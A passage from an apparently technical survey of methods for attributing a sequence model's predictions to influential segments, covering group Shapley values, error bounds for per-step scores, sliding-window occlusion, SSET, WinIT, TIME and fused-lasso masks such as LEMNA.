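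In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) object that this score depends on how everything else is grouped. Suppose the alert required four events. The first two, grouped as one segment, would score ½ if the other two also formed a single segment, but ⅓ if the other two were separate steps. Lee and colleagues therefore add a fifth condition, that a group's score must stay the same however the others are divided. They also relax two of the earlier conditions and prove that the only score satisfying the new set is the sum of the members' Shapley values.

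One objection comes from payment for training data, where an owner could earn more by splitting one collection among several shell companies. Time steps have no owners, but someone still has to decide how to divide the rest of a recording. *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (2023) raises the same objection about merging players. When the first two of three events become one player, the third event's score rises from ⅓ to ½, although its effect on the alert has not changed.

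The sum of Shapley values can depend on how the data are stored. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a credit model receives the number of payments under three months late, the number over three months late, and the applicant's income. For one applicant, the Shapley values of the two payment counts sum to about ½. If the bank replaces the first count with the total number of late payments, the sum becomes ⅔, although the data contain the same information and the model makes the same prediction. The pair's score does not change if the two counts are treated as one player. Storing two neighbouring voltage readings as a level and a difference could shift a segment's summed score in the same way.

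Raising an input can also lower the sum. Another of their models is F = σ(−10 + 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₃), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Raising x₁ from 2 to 4 while the other inputs stay at 2 can only raise the output. Yet the summed Shapley value of x₁ and x₂ falls from 1.33 to 1.16 and their summed integrated gradients fall from 2.00 to 1.50, while the group score stays at 1.00.

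Comparing each candidate segment with everything outside it avoids part of this dispute. The rest of the input is then always one player, so nobody has to choose how to divide it. However, the scores of different segments no longer add up to the total. Each of the three events would score ½ against the other two, so their scores would sum to 1½.

A misplaced boundary causes another discrepancy. The Shapley value splits the effect of each interaction equally among its members. In "the film was not worth the time", the summed score of a segment that ends at "not" therefore includes half the effect of the interaction between "not" and "worth", even though "worth" is outside the segment. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) proves that the gap between its score for a group and the sum of the members' Shapley values comes from interactions that include some but not all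 of the group's steps. Some of these interactions cross the group's boundary, as in this example, and others lie inside it.

### Counting the candidates

If step scores can't identify the best segment, the direct alternative is to run the model on every segment. An input of n steps has n(n + 1)/2 segments, or 500,500 for n = 1,000. If the steps need not be adjacent, it has 2ⁿ subsets, or about 10³⁰¹ for the same n. The table gives the number of model runs for an input of 1,000 steps, including one run on the intact input.

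| What to measure | Model runs |
|---|---|
| Remove each step alone | 1,001 |
| Remove each segment of up to 50 steps | 48,776 |
| Remove each segment of any length | 500,501 |
| Compute exact Shapley values for ten fixed segments | 1,024 |
| Test every scattered subset | about 10³⁰¹ |

At a millisecond per run, testing every segment takes a little over eight minutes, which is practical for one recording but slow for a hospital's archive. Testing every scattered subset would take too long no matter how fast each run was.

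Fixing the segments in advance makes exact Shapley values practical to compute. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, calculate that putting 50 inputs into five groups cuts the number of terms in the Shapley formula by a factor of more than 10¹³. This reduction requires choosing the groups first, so it doesn't help when a segment's boundaries are unknown.

Lee and colleagues' algorithm estimates the sum of a group's Shapley values faster by targeting the sum directly. For a group that makes up a fixed share of the data, the number of runs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the data, whereas estimating every member separately to the same accuracy would require a number that grows with the square of that size. But the guarantee assumes that adding or removing one item matters less as the collection grows. That is reasonable for one training example among thousands, but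 it can fail for words in a text, since a single "not" can reverse the judgement of a long review.

### How wrong must step scores be?

In a more general treatment, You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, looked for the smallest error that any list of step scores could achieve. For scores α₁, …, αₙ and a subset S, they define two errors, with zeros as the baseline:

- Insertion error: |F(x[S]) − F(x′) − Σ αₜ|, the mismatch when only S is present.
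- Deletion error: |F(x) − F(x[R]) − Σ αₜ|, the mismatch when S is removed.

Both sums run over the steps in S. The total error is the sum of the mismatches over all 2ⁿ subsets, and linear programming finds the scores that minimise it.

Their main theorem covers functions whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose steps form three blocks of equal size, A, B and C. The output is a binomial, the product of all steps in A and B plus the product of all steps in B and C. For any list of step scores, the total insertion error is at least the value of a certain linear program. A companion theorem gives a similar bound on deletion error for a single product of all the steps.

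Neither theorem includes a formula for how the bound grows. You et al. solved the programs numerically for inputs of 2 to 20 steps and fitted exponential curves to the results. They conjecture that the growth remains exponential for longer inputs.

The total deletion error grows with the length of the input because the number of subsets doubles with each added step, but the average error per subset falls. For a single product of 20 steps, the best scores can all be equal by symmetry, and a score of 1/10 per step gives the minimum total error of 184,755. That is an average of 0.18 over the 1,048,576 subsets. The average is 0.25 for 10 steps and 0.08 for 100.

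Insertion error gives an even odder result, because a map that scores every step 0 can be almost perfect by this measure. For the binomial with 18 steps, the output that the map should explain is 2. The blank map's mismatches come only from subsets that contain at least one of the two products in full, and they total 128 over 262,144 subsets, an average of 0.0005. The average is this low because nearly every random subset is missing at least one step from each product, and the model outputs 0 on those subsets.

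Segments are a harder test of per-step scores than random subsets because their lengths vary more. When the output is the product of 20 steps, most random subsets contain about ten steps, so a score of 1/10 per step gives roughly the right total. For segments, adding these scores predicts that removing one step lowers the output by 0.1 and removing all 20 lowers it by 2, but the true effect is 1 in both cases. Over all 210 segments, the average error is 0.48.

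These bounds do not show that step scores fail for any particular trained network. If a network's output is a sum of separate effects, its step scores can have zero error. A real network may be close to such a sum or close to a product, and only measurements on the network can determine which. You et al. also present the bounds as a limit on the performance of models that compute their output as a sum of per-step terms. But the bounds apply to errors on partial inputs. In You et al.'s definition of these models, the weight on each term can depend on the entire input, so the terms can still add up to the right prediction when the input is complete.

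Scoring groups removes the error for these functions. The group of A and B and the group of B and C each get a score of 1. Insertion counts a group only if all of it is present, and deletion counts it if any part is removed, so both errors are zero. More generally, You et al. prove that a polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups to bring both errors to zero. The groups may overlap and need not be segments, and the theorem assumes that the right groups are already known.

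Their model, also called Sum-of-Parts, learns the groups:

1. An attention module proposes up to 20 masks for each input, each of which keeps the 20% of the input with the highest attention.
2. An existing trained network, with its weights frozen, makes a prediction from each masked input.
3. A second attention module weights these predictions, giving many of them a weight of zero, and the model outputs their weighted sum.

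On ImageNet-S, a set of labelled photographs, the model had an error rate of 26.7%, the lowest among the self-explaining models compared, while the original network's rate was 9.7%. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension test, the model's error rate was 36.6%, the same as that of a model built from RISE, an older attribution method, and the original network's was 31.8%. Performance on the photographs levelled off at five groups, and the error rate was six percentage points higher with two groups than with five. The weighted sum accurately describes how the new model reaches its output, but on photographs that model makes nearly three times as many errors as the original network. Its groups are scattered subsets, so it does not locate an influential segment either.

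### The state in which a segment begins

Even the joint effect of a segment depends on the steps before it, because those steps determine the hidden state with which a recurrent network starts reading the segment. Suppose the state is 1 at the start of a review, "not" changes it to −1, and the phrase "worth the time" adds the current state to the output. The phrase then contributes −1 if "not" comes before it and 1 otherwise.

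Removing a segment also changes the network's state as it processes everything that follows. The measured effect of "not" therefore includes the change in how the network processes "worth". Attention creates the same dependence in transformers, and the dependence runs in both directions if later words can affect earlier positions.

Jin and colleagues respond by averaging over contexts. To score a phrase p, they replace the N words around it with samples and measure the effect of removing p each time:

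score(p) = average over sampled contexts of [F(context with p) − F(context without p)]

With N = 1, the sampled contexts for "very" in "The film is very interesting" vary the adjacent words, "is" and "interesting". An exact phrase may appear only a few times in the training data, so Jin and colleagues draw the replacements from a language model trained on the same text. Contextual decomposition, which splits an LSTM's hidden state into a phrase's contribution and the rest, also tries to isolate the phrase, but they show that its scores still depend on the surrounding words.

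Averaging a phrase's effect over sampled contexts describes what the phrase usually does in a model. If half of the sampled contexts contain "not", the score of "worth the time" in the toy model is 0, although the phrase changes the output by 1 in every context, because the increases and decreases cancel. The effect in the actual context is more relevant to a patient or a reviewer who wants to know what caused one particular output.

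### Inputs unlike the training data

When a segment is removed, a baseline has to fill the gap, and longer gaps are harder to fill plausibly. As a rough illustration, suppose each replaced reading independently has a 99% chance of fitting in with the recording. A gap of 50 readings then has a 61% chance of looking realistic throughout, and a gap of 500 has less than a 1% chance.

The network's output on an unrealistic input may reveal little about how it handles real ones. For example, two heartbeat classifiers could agree on every real recording, but output 0 and 1 respectively when the input contains a long flat stretch. Replacing a segment with a flat line would then give that segment very different scores under the two models.

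Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, derived a limit on this disagreement. Let Q be the probability that the filled-in input is realistic, and let both models' outputs lie between −1 and 1. If the models agree on all realistic inputs, their outputs after removal differ by at most

2(1 − Q)

The limit is 0.1 when Q = 0.95 and 2 when Q = 0. Since 2 is the full range of the outputs, agreement on real data does not constrain the scores in that case. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers exploited this to hide a model's use of sensitive information from SHAP and a related method.

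Instead of a fixed baseline, one can fill the gap with values from other inputs in the data. These look natural within the gap but may not match what surrounds it. For example, a heartbeat from another patient can come at the wrong moment. Another option, used in FIT, is to sample values that fit the remaining input, which keeps the whole input realistic. If the sampling is exact, two models that agree on real data then get the same scores.

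Realistic replacements can also hide influence. If a generator replaces one of the twelve abnormally wide heartbeats in the earlier example, it will probably produce another wide beat, because the other eleven are wide. The output then stays the same, so the removed beat scores close to 0. This score correctly measures what the beat adds to the rest of the recording, but it does not show whether the network used that beat.

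Averaging over many baselines reduces the bias against inputs that are close to a single baseline. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, found that an all-black baseline gave dark parts of an image little credit because they barely differed from it. Using 1,000 random training images as baselines gave dark pixels much more credit. A baseline of zeros likewise gives little credit to voltage readings near zero. Chen and colleagues also suggest drawing baselines from similar cases, such as older men for a 74-year-old man, which may produce fewer unrealistic combinations.

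### Longer segments score higher

If every step raises the output a little, a longer segment always has a larger effect than the shorter ones inside it, so the whole input ranks first. Suppose a spike of 10 readings adds 0.3 to the output and every other reading adds 0.001. A stretch of 500 ordinary readings then adds 0.5 and ranks above the spike. Removing a long segment also tends to leave a less realistic input, which can change the output for reasons unrelated to what the segment contained.

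Dividing a segment's influence by its length favors segments that are too short. The spike averages 0.03 per reading, but if its tallest reading adds 0.05, that reading alone ranks above the whole spike. Search methods therefore use other corrections for length, and evaluations compare a segment with random segments of the same length.

### When step scores are enough

Adding up step scores works well when interactions between steps are weak or stay within groups. Jullum and colleagues prove that the Shapley values of a group's members sum to the group's score as a single player when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. Steps inside a group may interact freely. In F = x₁x₂ + x₃, the first two steps have Shapley values of ½ each, and the pair scores 1. Occlusion would give each of the two steps 1, and their total of 2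 would overstate the pair's score.

Some networks come close to the first condition. A convolutional network that averages its last layer and applies a linear function to the result can combine only steps within the range of its filters, while a recurrent network has no such limit. If the convolutional network's range is 13 steps, segments further apart contribute separately, and only interactions across a segment boundary make the sum inexact.

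Whether step effects add up also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose two distant heartbeats each add 2 to the log-odds of a fault, from a starting value of 0. Their joint effect on that scale is 4, the sum of their separate effects. Converted to probabilities, the output is 50% with neither beat, 88% with one and 98% with both. Removing either beat lowers the probability by 10 points, while removing both lowers it by 48. The beats' effects are therefore additive in log-odds but strongly redundant in probability, so it makes sense to compute step scores before the final conversion to a probability.

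Researchers do add up scores in practice. Chen, Lundberg and Lee summed the scores of individual genes to rank gene sets in models of Alzheimer's disease and breast cancer, adjusting for genes that belonged to several sets. The highest-ranking sets matched earlier medical findings, which makes the rankings plausible, but the researchers did not check the sums by removing whole sets from the input.

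Such a check can take little compute. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) describes a measure computed by removing random subsets of features and correlating the change in output with the sum of their scores. For a sequence, one could remove 200 random segments of various lengths, which would take 201 model runs, including one on the intact sequence. A low correlation would show that step scores are a poor guide to segments in that network. A high correlation would support using the scores to rank candidate segments, but not to estimate the size of an effect, since the correlation would still be perfect if every sum were three times too large.

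## Scanning windows of the input

The search for an influential segment that takes the least compute looks for a stretch of the input with high step scores, using scores that an attribution method has already computed. It needs no further runs of the model, but any errors in the scores carry over to the result. The alternative is to replace one window of the input after another and run the model each time. This measures the joint effect of the steps in a window but takes much more compute. In both kinds of search, how length is treated largely determines which segment ranks highest.

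### The best stretch of a score map

Suppose six time steps have the scores 0.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0, 0.7 and 0.1. The whole input has the highest sum, 2.6, because no score is negative. Step 2 alone has the highest mean, 0.9, so neither the sum nor the mean is much use here for finding a segment.

One correction subtracts a constant c from every score before adding. If sₜ is the score of step t, the value of the segment [a, b] becomes

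Σₜ (sₜ − c), with t running from a to b

Each extra step now costs c, so extending a segment pays only if the added stretch averages more than c.

| c | Step 2 | Steps 2–3 | Steps 2–5 | Steps 1–6 | Best segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.6 | The whole input |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | Steps 2–5 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Steps 2–3 |
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0 | −1 | −2.5 | Step 2 |

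Steps 4 and 5 average 0.35, so the best segment changes between c = 0.3 and c = 0.4. The scores give no basis for choosing between the two.

Finding the best segment takes a single pass. The best segment ending at step t either extends the best one ending at t − 1 or starts afresh, so its value is

Bₜ = max(Bₜ₋₁, 0) + sₜ − c

With c = 0.4, the values are −0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. The segment ends at step 3, where the value is highest (0.9), and begins at step 2, the last fresh start. An electrocardiogram of 5,000 readings has 12.5 million segments but needs only 5,000 such updates.

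A simpler method keeps every unbroken run of steps that score above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, it returns steps 2–3 and step 5 as separate segments because step 4 scores zero. This is a drawback on jagged score maps, where neighbouring readings of the same spike may have very different scores. The maximum-sum method continues a segment across a gap if the scores beyond it are high enough to outweigh the low scores in it.

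The constant c must also be proportional to the scores. Setting it to the mean of the map ensures this, and in the example gives c = 0.43 and selects steps 2–3. But this rule selects a segment from any map that isn't perfectly flat, even if the map is pure noise.

### Comparing scores with chance

Genomics has a method for telling high scores from noise. Given a DNA sequence, with each letter as one time step, a network can learn to predict where a transcription factor (a protein that switches genes on or off) will bind. The protein recognises a short pattern of letters, or motif, and biologists want to know which stretches of DNA the network treats as motifs.

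*Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (2018) describes the search:

1. Add up the step scores in every window of a fixed width, moving one letter at a time.
2. Do the same for shuffled sequences, which keep the frequency of each pair of neighbouring letters but break up longer patterns. Without shuffled sequences, the method draws chance values from a Laplace curve, which has a sharp peak and long tails.
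3. Fit a curve that estimates, from a window's total, how likely the window is to come from real rather than shuffled DNA. Positive and negative totals have separate curves.
4. Keep the windows beyond the cutoff that gives an acceptable false discovery rate, the expected share of finds that are due to chance.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 real windows pass a cutoff, and 20 of 10,000 shuffled windows pass it too. Then about a tenth of the 200 real windows probably passed by chance.

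The cutoff has a clearer meaning than the constant c, but the user still chooses the width of the window. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) reports that, by default, TF-MoDISco returned longer patterns than the other methods in the comparison. The researchers trimmed these patterns to the same width as the others, keeping the most informative part, so they set the boundaries themselves.

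Shuffling also works better for letters than for voltages. Shuffling a heartbeat recording fills it with abrupt jumps, so nearly any stretch of a real recording would stand out against it. A fairer comparison would use realistic recordings that lack the event in question, but these may be hard to find.

### Letting the model set the length

Comparing only windows of equal length removes the bias towards long or short ones, but leaves the length to choose. Paredes Cetina, Benguessoum and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification*, use the model's output to choose it. Their method, CONFETTI, produces counterfactual explanations, which are altered versions of an input that the model puts in a different class:

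1. Find the most similar recording that the model assigns to another class with at least a set confidence.
2. Score each time step of this neighbour with a class activation map, which weights the activations in a convolutional network's last layer by their contribution to the class.
3. Find the window of length 2 with the highest total score. Each move of the window takes one addition and one subtraction.
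4. Copy the neighbour's values in that window into the original recording and run the model.
5. If the model's confidence in the neighbour's class is still too low, increase the length by one and search again.

In the six-step example, the best windows of lengths 2, 3 and 4 are steps 2–3, 1–3 and 2–5, respectively. The length-3 window includes the weak step 1 because its score of 0.1 is higher than step 4's score of 0.

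For a recording of 1,000 steps, this search runs the model at most 999 times, compared with 500,500 times for trying every segment. CONFETTI reduces the number of runs by testing only one window per length, so it can miss a shorter window that would also have changed the class. The search also relies on scores computed for the neighbour, so it starts in the wrong place if the original recording has an abnormal beat at two seconds but the neighbour's most clearly normal beat comes at six.

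A later stage searches the window for smaller sets of changes, and the set it finds may be scattered. On seven data sets, Paredes Cetina and colleagues report at least 10% higher confidence in the new class than with earlier counterfactual methods. This measures how convincingly the altered recordings change class, but not whether the window contains what drove the original prediction.

Activations inside a convolutional network can also mark segments directly. In *Interpreting Deep Temporal Neural Networks by Selective Visualization of Internally Activated Nodes*, Cho, Chang and colleagues (2020) take the highest 5% of activations in each channel (the output of one filter across all positions) and mark every input step that feeds into them. The architecture therefore fixes the basic length of a segment, regardless of the length of the event in the data. In one network they tested, this length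 ranged from 15 steps in the earliest layer to 91 in the deepest.

Cho and colleagues tested the segments by leaving them intact and disturbing the other readings. With random noise, the activations in the channels changed about 5% less than when they instead kept the same number of readings chosen by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network as scores. With zeros, the difference ranged from 6% in favour of the segments to 0.4% against them. The gains are small and concern activations inside the network, which may have little effect on the final classification.

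Searches for known patterns have a different weakness, because the same pattern can mean different things in different contexts. A spike in heart rate, for example, may be normal during exercise and alarming at rest. Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoLaX* that existing explainers score a pattern largely without regard to the sequence around it. The methods they discuss include Implet, which attributes a classifier's predictions to short segments. CoLaX learns a set of short patterns, measures how well each one matches at every time step, and multiplies the match by weights that depend on the whole sequence. Runs of steps where the weighted match is above a threshold become candidate segments. CoLaX then scores these segments by running the original model with different combinations of them replaced.

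On synthetic data where the same pattern mattered in some contexts and not in others, CoLaX raised the area under the precision–recall curve by an average of 30% over the best competing method. CoLaX was designed to handle exactly this dependence on context. The objection is also weaker against scans of ordinary step scores, such as integrated gradients, which already depend on the rest of the recording because the method computes them from the model's response to all of it.

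### Sliding occlusion

The most direct way to query the model is to slide a window of w steps along the input, replace its contents and record the fall in the output:

score(s) = F(x) − F(x with steps s to s + w − 1 replaced)

A window of length w has n − w + 1 positions in an input of length n. For a recording of 5,000 readings and a window of 50, the model runs 4,951 times, plus once on the intact recording. Moving the window 25 readings at a time cuts the number of positions to 199 but makes the boundaries coarser.

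The width determines what the scan can detect. Suppose a QRS complex covers 50 readings, and a classifier recognises it as long as any 20 of them remain. The window then has to cover at least 31 of the 50 before the output changes:

| Window width | Positions at which the output falls | Readings covered by those windows |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 39 | 88 |
| 200 | 189 | 388 |

The narrow window misses the complex. The widest window detects it but spreads the signal over nearly eight times the complex's true length. Scanning at several widths helps, and three widths take only about three times as much computation as one. The results still need a correction for length.

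A single window also can't isolate the joint effect of two distant segments that can substitute for each other, because a window covering both would also replace everything between them. Replacing two windows at once would solve this, but an input of 1,000 steps has 406,351 pairs of non-overlapping 50-step windows.

### Windows that grow until the prediction drops

In *SSET*, Fouladgar, Alirezaie and Främling (2024) start with a narrow window and widen it only as far as necessary. They wanted to explain a convolutional network that recognises emotional states from body sensors. A single sensor reading rarely matters because bodily reactions to a stimulus span many readings.

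SSET works in two stages. In the swapping stage, it replaces one whole signal, such as skin conductance, with the same signal from a similar training recording of another class. It keeps the signals whose replacement lowers the predicted class's score to 0.5 or below. If no single signal does so, it tries pairs. In the sliding stage, it replaces only a window of the selected signal, starting with three consecutive steps. If no window position lowers the score enough, SSET widens the window on both sides and scans again.

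The step at the centre of a successful window then receives the score

min(drop in the output + 0.1 × exp(−w/n), 1)

where w is the window's width and n the length of the recording. The other steps in the window receive 90% of this, and a step that lies in several windows keeps its highest score. The second term rewards short windows, but only slightly. For a recording of 30 steps, it is 0.09 for a window of three and 0.04 for a window of 30. The stopping rule does most of the work of keeping segments short.

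Fouladgar and colleagues tested SSET on two data sets. WESAD contains eight signals from people in neutral, amused, stressed and meditative states, and MAHNOB-HCI seven from people who were amused, happy or surprised. They cut the signals into three-second recordings of 30 steps and explained 200 from each data set. The most common window width was 11 steps on WESAD and 8 on MAHNOB-HCI, or about a second of data. In 5% of cases, five steps or fewer were enough.

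Changing the readings that SSET selected lowered the output by an average of 0.10 on WESAD and 0.07 on MAHNOB-HCI, compared with 0.04 and 0.03 for integrated gradients. SSET's averages are surprisingly small for a method that searches for large drops, and one recording that the paper presents in detail had a drop of 0.8. The comparison also favours SSET because it chooses both the segment and its replacement by their effect on the output. Dynamask, a method that learns a mask, scored zero on both data sets because its mask never moved from its starting value of 0.5, so this was more a failed run than a fair test of the method.

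The search is slow even on such short inputs. SSET took about three hours on WESAD, while integrated gradients took about a minute. The replacements come from other people's recordings, so they may not match the readings around the window. If two separate parts of a signal each support the prediction, no short window lowers the score, and SSET keeps widening the window until it covers both.

### Crediting a step for later predictions

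The FIT score measures how far a new reading shifts the prediction, but it misses effects that arrive later. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2023) introduces WinIT, which extends FIT to several predictions after each reading.

Let i[a, b] be the change in the prediction at step b when one variable is missing from step a to step b. A separate network fills the gap with plausible values, based on the readings before a, and WinIT averages over three samples. The score of the reading at step a for the prediction at step b is

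I(a, b) = i[a, b] − i[a + 1, b]

When a = b, the score is i[b, b]. The subtraction is necessary because neighbouring readings carry much of the same information. If WinIT removed only a patient's blood pressure at noon, the model could nearly recover it from the reading at one o'clock. WinIT instead removes both and subtracts the effect of removing the later one alone, which isolates what the noon reading adds. WinIT then averages I(a, b) over up to N predictions, starting with the one at step a.

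For a single prediction, adding these scores from step a to step b gives i[a, b], the joint effect of the whole run, because the intermediate terms cancel. Step scores usually lack this property, and these have it only for runs of at most N steps that end where the model makes the prediction.

The split within the run is less reliable, because WinIT always removes the latest readings first. The earlier of two readings gets all the credit if either is enough to sustain a prediction, and the later one gets it all if the prediction needs both. For example, a review's score might stay at 0 after "not" and fall to −1 after "worth". If blanks replace the removed words, removing "worth" changes the score by 1, and so does removing both words. "Not" therefore scores 0, as it did with FIT.

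WinIT solves the problem of delay. Leung and colleagues simulated three series in which a spike in the first switched the label, either at once or two steps later. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for finding the spike.

| Method | Immediate effect | Effect two steps later |
|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 |
| Occlusion with values drawn from the data | 0.944 | 0.005 |
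| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 |

FIT fails almost completely on the delayed effect because the prediction doesn't change when the spike occurs. WinIT needs an N of at least 3 to cover the spike and the two steps after it. Larger values of N hardly changed the result.

On intensive-care records from the MIMIC-III database, removing the 50 readings per patient that scored highest under WinIT, with N = 10, lowered the area under the ROC curve by 0.099. The drop was 0.082 with Dynamask and 0.073 with FIT. Removing a reading in this test also removed every later value of the same variable, which favours methods that select early readings. Under a stricter rule, which stopped removing values once the variable had changed substantially, the drop with WinIT was 0.076, still the largest among the methods tested.

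WinIT is less sensitive to the choice of window than sliding occlusion is. If N is too small, WinIT misses delayed effects, but the main drawback of a larger N is a longer run time, which grows in proportion to N. However, WinIT uses windows only to score individual readings. Leung and colleagues leave identifying patterns that span several readings and choosing N automatically to future work.

### One window per variable

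A hospital about to adopt a model may care less about what the model relies on for one patient than about which stretch of the records it generally relies on. *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (Sood and Craven, 2022) introduces TIME, a method that looks for the most important window of each variable across a whole data set.

TIME replaces a window of one variable with the same window from another patient, and measures how much the model's loss, its average prediction error, increases. It repeats this with many random pairings of patients. A window therefore counts as important only if the model predicts worse without it, and not merely if the output changes. The search has four steps:

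1. Swap the variable's entire series between patients to get its overall importance.
2. Find the longest opening stretch whose importance is below a small share of the overall figure, (1 − γ)/2.
3. Find the longest closing stretch that meets the same condition.
4. Report what lies between them as the important window.

The user sets γ. At 0.99, each discarded stretch may have at most 0.5% of the overall importance, and at 0.9, at most 5%. TIME finds both boundaries by binary search, which halves the range of possible positions at each trial. For a series of 48 steps, this takes about six trials per boundary, instead of testing all 1,176 possible segments. Each trial still takes a lot of computation, because it runs the model on the whole data set at least 50 times.

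The search assumes that each variable has one important window. Sood and Craven expect that if there are several, TIME will report a single long window that contains them all. But it may not do so when the windows are redundant. Suppose a model needs a patient's temperature at either hour 5 or hour 40, but not both. Swapping the first 39 hours does no harm, because hour 40 is still intact, so TIME discards them. It then reports a short window starting at hour 40 and misses hour 5.

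After finding a window, TIME tests whether the order of the values inside it matters. It shuffles those values within each patient's record and measures the loss again. A model that uses the average blood pressure over twelve hours would predict as well after the shuffle, while one that responds to falling pressure would do worse. Methods that only replace values cannot make this distinction. TIME tests the order only if the variable and its window have passed significance tests, and it controls the false discovery rate across all tests.

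Sood and Craven compared TIME with other methods on 100 simulated models. Each model took ten variables with 20 time steps as input, and used one window from each of five of them. The other methods scored individual time steps.

| Method | Relevant steps found | Irrelevant steps among those reported | Windows reported (true number: 5) | Median run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | 92% | 5% | 4.9 | 371 s |
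| Swapping single steps between cases | 82% | 18% | 9.3 | 1,478 s |
| SAGE, based on Shapley values | 79% | 21% | 11.1 | 15,384 s |
| Replacing single steps with zeros | 67% | 33% | 8.1 | 29 s |

The second row is the most informative comparison, because it uses the same kind of replacement as TIME but without windows. With windows, TIME found more of the relevant steps in a quarter of the time. Windows also helped with significance tests, as the method found only 31% of the relevant steps when each step had to pass its own test. But the simulated models had exactly one window per relevant variable, as TIME assumes, so these figures are little evidence of how well it works on models that use several windows per variable.

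The test on real data used an LSTM trained on MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. TIME selected 31 of the 76 variables, and nearly all the windows covered the most recent hours. The order of the readings mattered for some variables, which suggests that the LSTM had learned to use trends.

Sood and Craven then set everything outside the windows to zero and retrained the LSTM. The area under the ROC curve was 0.835, compared with 0.838 for the original LSTM and 0.801 for 31 randomly chosen variables and windows. Swapping single steps gave a slightly higher score, 0.837, but the selected steps were spread over 225 separate windows. Retraining shows that the windows contain nearly all the useful information, but not that the original LSTM relied on them, since a new network can learn to use whatever data remain.

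### Cost, length and interactions

The methods differ most in how they set the length of a segment and how often they run the model.

| Method | What it scans | What sets the length | Computation after the step scores, if any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-sum segment | Step scores | The constant c | One pass over the scores |
| TF-MoDISco | Step scores | The user | Step scores for shuffled sequences |
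| CONFETTI, first stage | Activation map of a neighbour | A change of class | Up to n − 1 runs |
| Sliding occlusion | Output | The user | n − w + 1 runs |
| SSET | Output | A fall to 0.5 or below | About n runs per signal and width |
| WinIT | Successive predictions | The user, through N | Grows in proportion to N |
| TIME | Loss over a data set | The share γ | Many passes over the data per variable |

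A scan of step scores can't find an interaction that the scores have missed. If two neighbouring heartbeats are redundant and occlusion gives both a score of 0, the scan won't find them with any constant or window width. Replacing a window that covers both beats measures their joint effect directly, but still misses redundancy between the window and a distant part of the input.

Combining the two kinds of scan takes few model runs. For a recording of 5,000 readings, one could take the 100 best segments from a score map, add the 199 positions of a coarse occlusion scan, and run the model on each. This takes 300 runs, including one on the intact recording. The score map supplies candidates with precise boundaries, and the coarse scan can catch redundant steps that the map leaves blank.

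Scanning more windows also makes a misleading result more likely. Some replacements lower the output because they create an unnatural input, and a search for the largest drop favours those windows. If one replacement in 1,000 does this, a scan of 500,500 segments will contain about 500 such replacements. Testing the top-ranked segment again with a different kind of replacement takes one extra run and would expose many of these cases.

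## Masks and surrogate models that favour runs of neighbouring steps

A window scan needs a width, and trying many widths means evaluating the model many times. Masks avoid this choice by giving each time step a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the step to keep. An optimiser adjusts all the weights together. If the loss penalises every difference between neighbouring weights, the kept steps tend to form runs, and the optimisation determines where each run starts and ends.

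### The cost of a boundary

Suppose a mask m keeps step t when mₜ = 1 and drops it when mₜ = 0. A typical method looks for the mask with the lowest value of

E(m) + λ₁ Σ mₜ + λ₂ Σ |mₜ₊₁ − mₜ|

The error E(m) measures how far the model's output on the masked input is from its original output. The next term adds λ₁ for each kept step, and the last adds λ₂ each time the mask changes between neighbouring steps. The mask changes twice for a run of ten kept steps, once at each end, but twenty times for ten isolated steps. The table gives the total penalty for λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 2, assuming no kept step lies at either end of the input.

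| Ten kept steps | Changes in the mask | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One run of ten | 2 | 14 |
| Two runs of five | 4 | 18 |
| Ten isolated steps | 20 | 50 |

A run of 500 steps also has only two changes, so segments of any length can emerge. There is no need to list candidate segments, because the last term compares only neighbouring steps.

The absolute value keeps the boundaries sharp. A rise from 0 to 1 adds λ₂ to the penalty whether it happens at once or in ten steps of 0.1. With squared differences, the gradual rise would add a tenth as much as the single jump, so the optimiser would blur the edges.

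The technique comes from the fused lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the size of the coefficients and the differences between neighbouring ones. *Bayesian Fused Lasso Modeling for Binary Data* (2023) explains that the fused lasso can make some coefficients exactly zero and some neighbouring coefficients exactly equal, so it selects and merges inputs at the same time.

### LEMNA: regression with grouped coefficients

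Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, applied the fused lasso to neural networks in computer security. They wanted to improve on LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting one linear regression to the model's outputs on altered copies of the input. Such a surrogate treats the steps as independent, although a recurrent network combines them, and it fits badly where the model's output bends sharply. LEMNA changes the regression:

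1. Create many altered copies of the input and record the classifier's output for each.
2. Fit a mixture of K linear regressions, y ≈ Σₖ πₖ(βₖ · x), where the weights πₖ add up to 1. Within each regression, the differences between neighbouring coefficients may add up to at most S.
3. Take the regression that fits best near the original input and rank the steps by their coefficients.

A smaller S has the same effect as a larger λ₂. Guo and colleagues illustrate the purpose of the limit with a review containing the phrase "not worth the price", which an explanation should highlight as a whole. But grouping can hide differences between the words. Suppose their coefficients would be 0.9, 0.7, 0 and 0.4 without the limit. A tight limit could pull them all to about 0.5. The total would still be 2, but "the" would appear to matter as much as "not".

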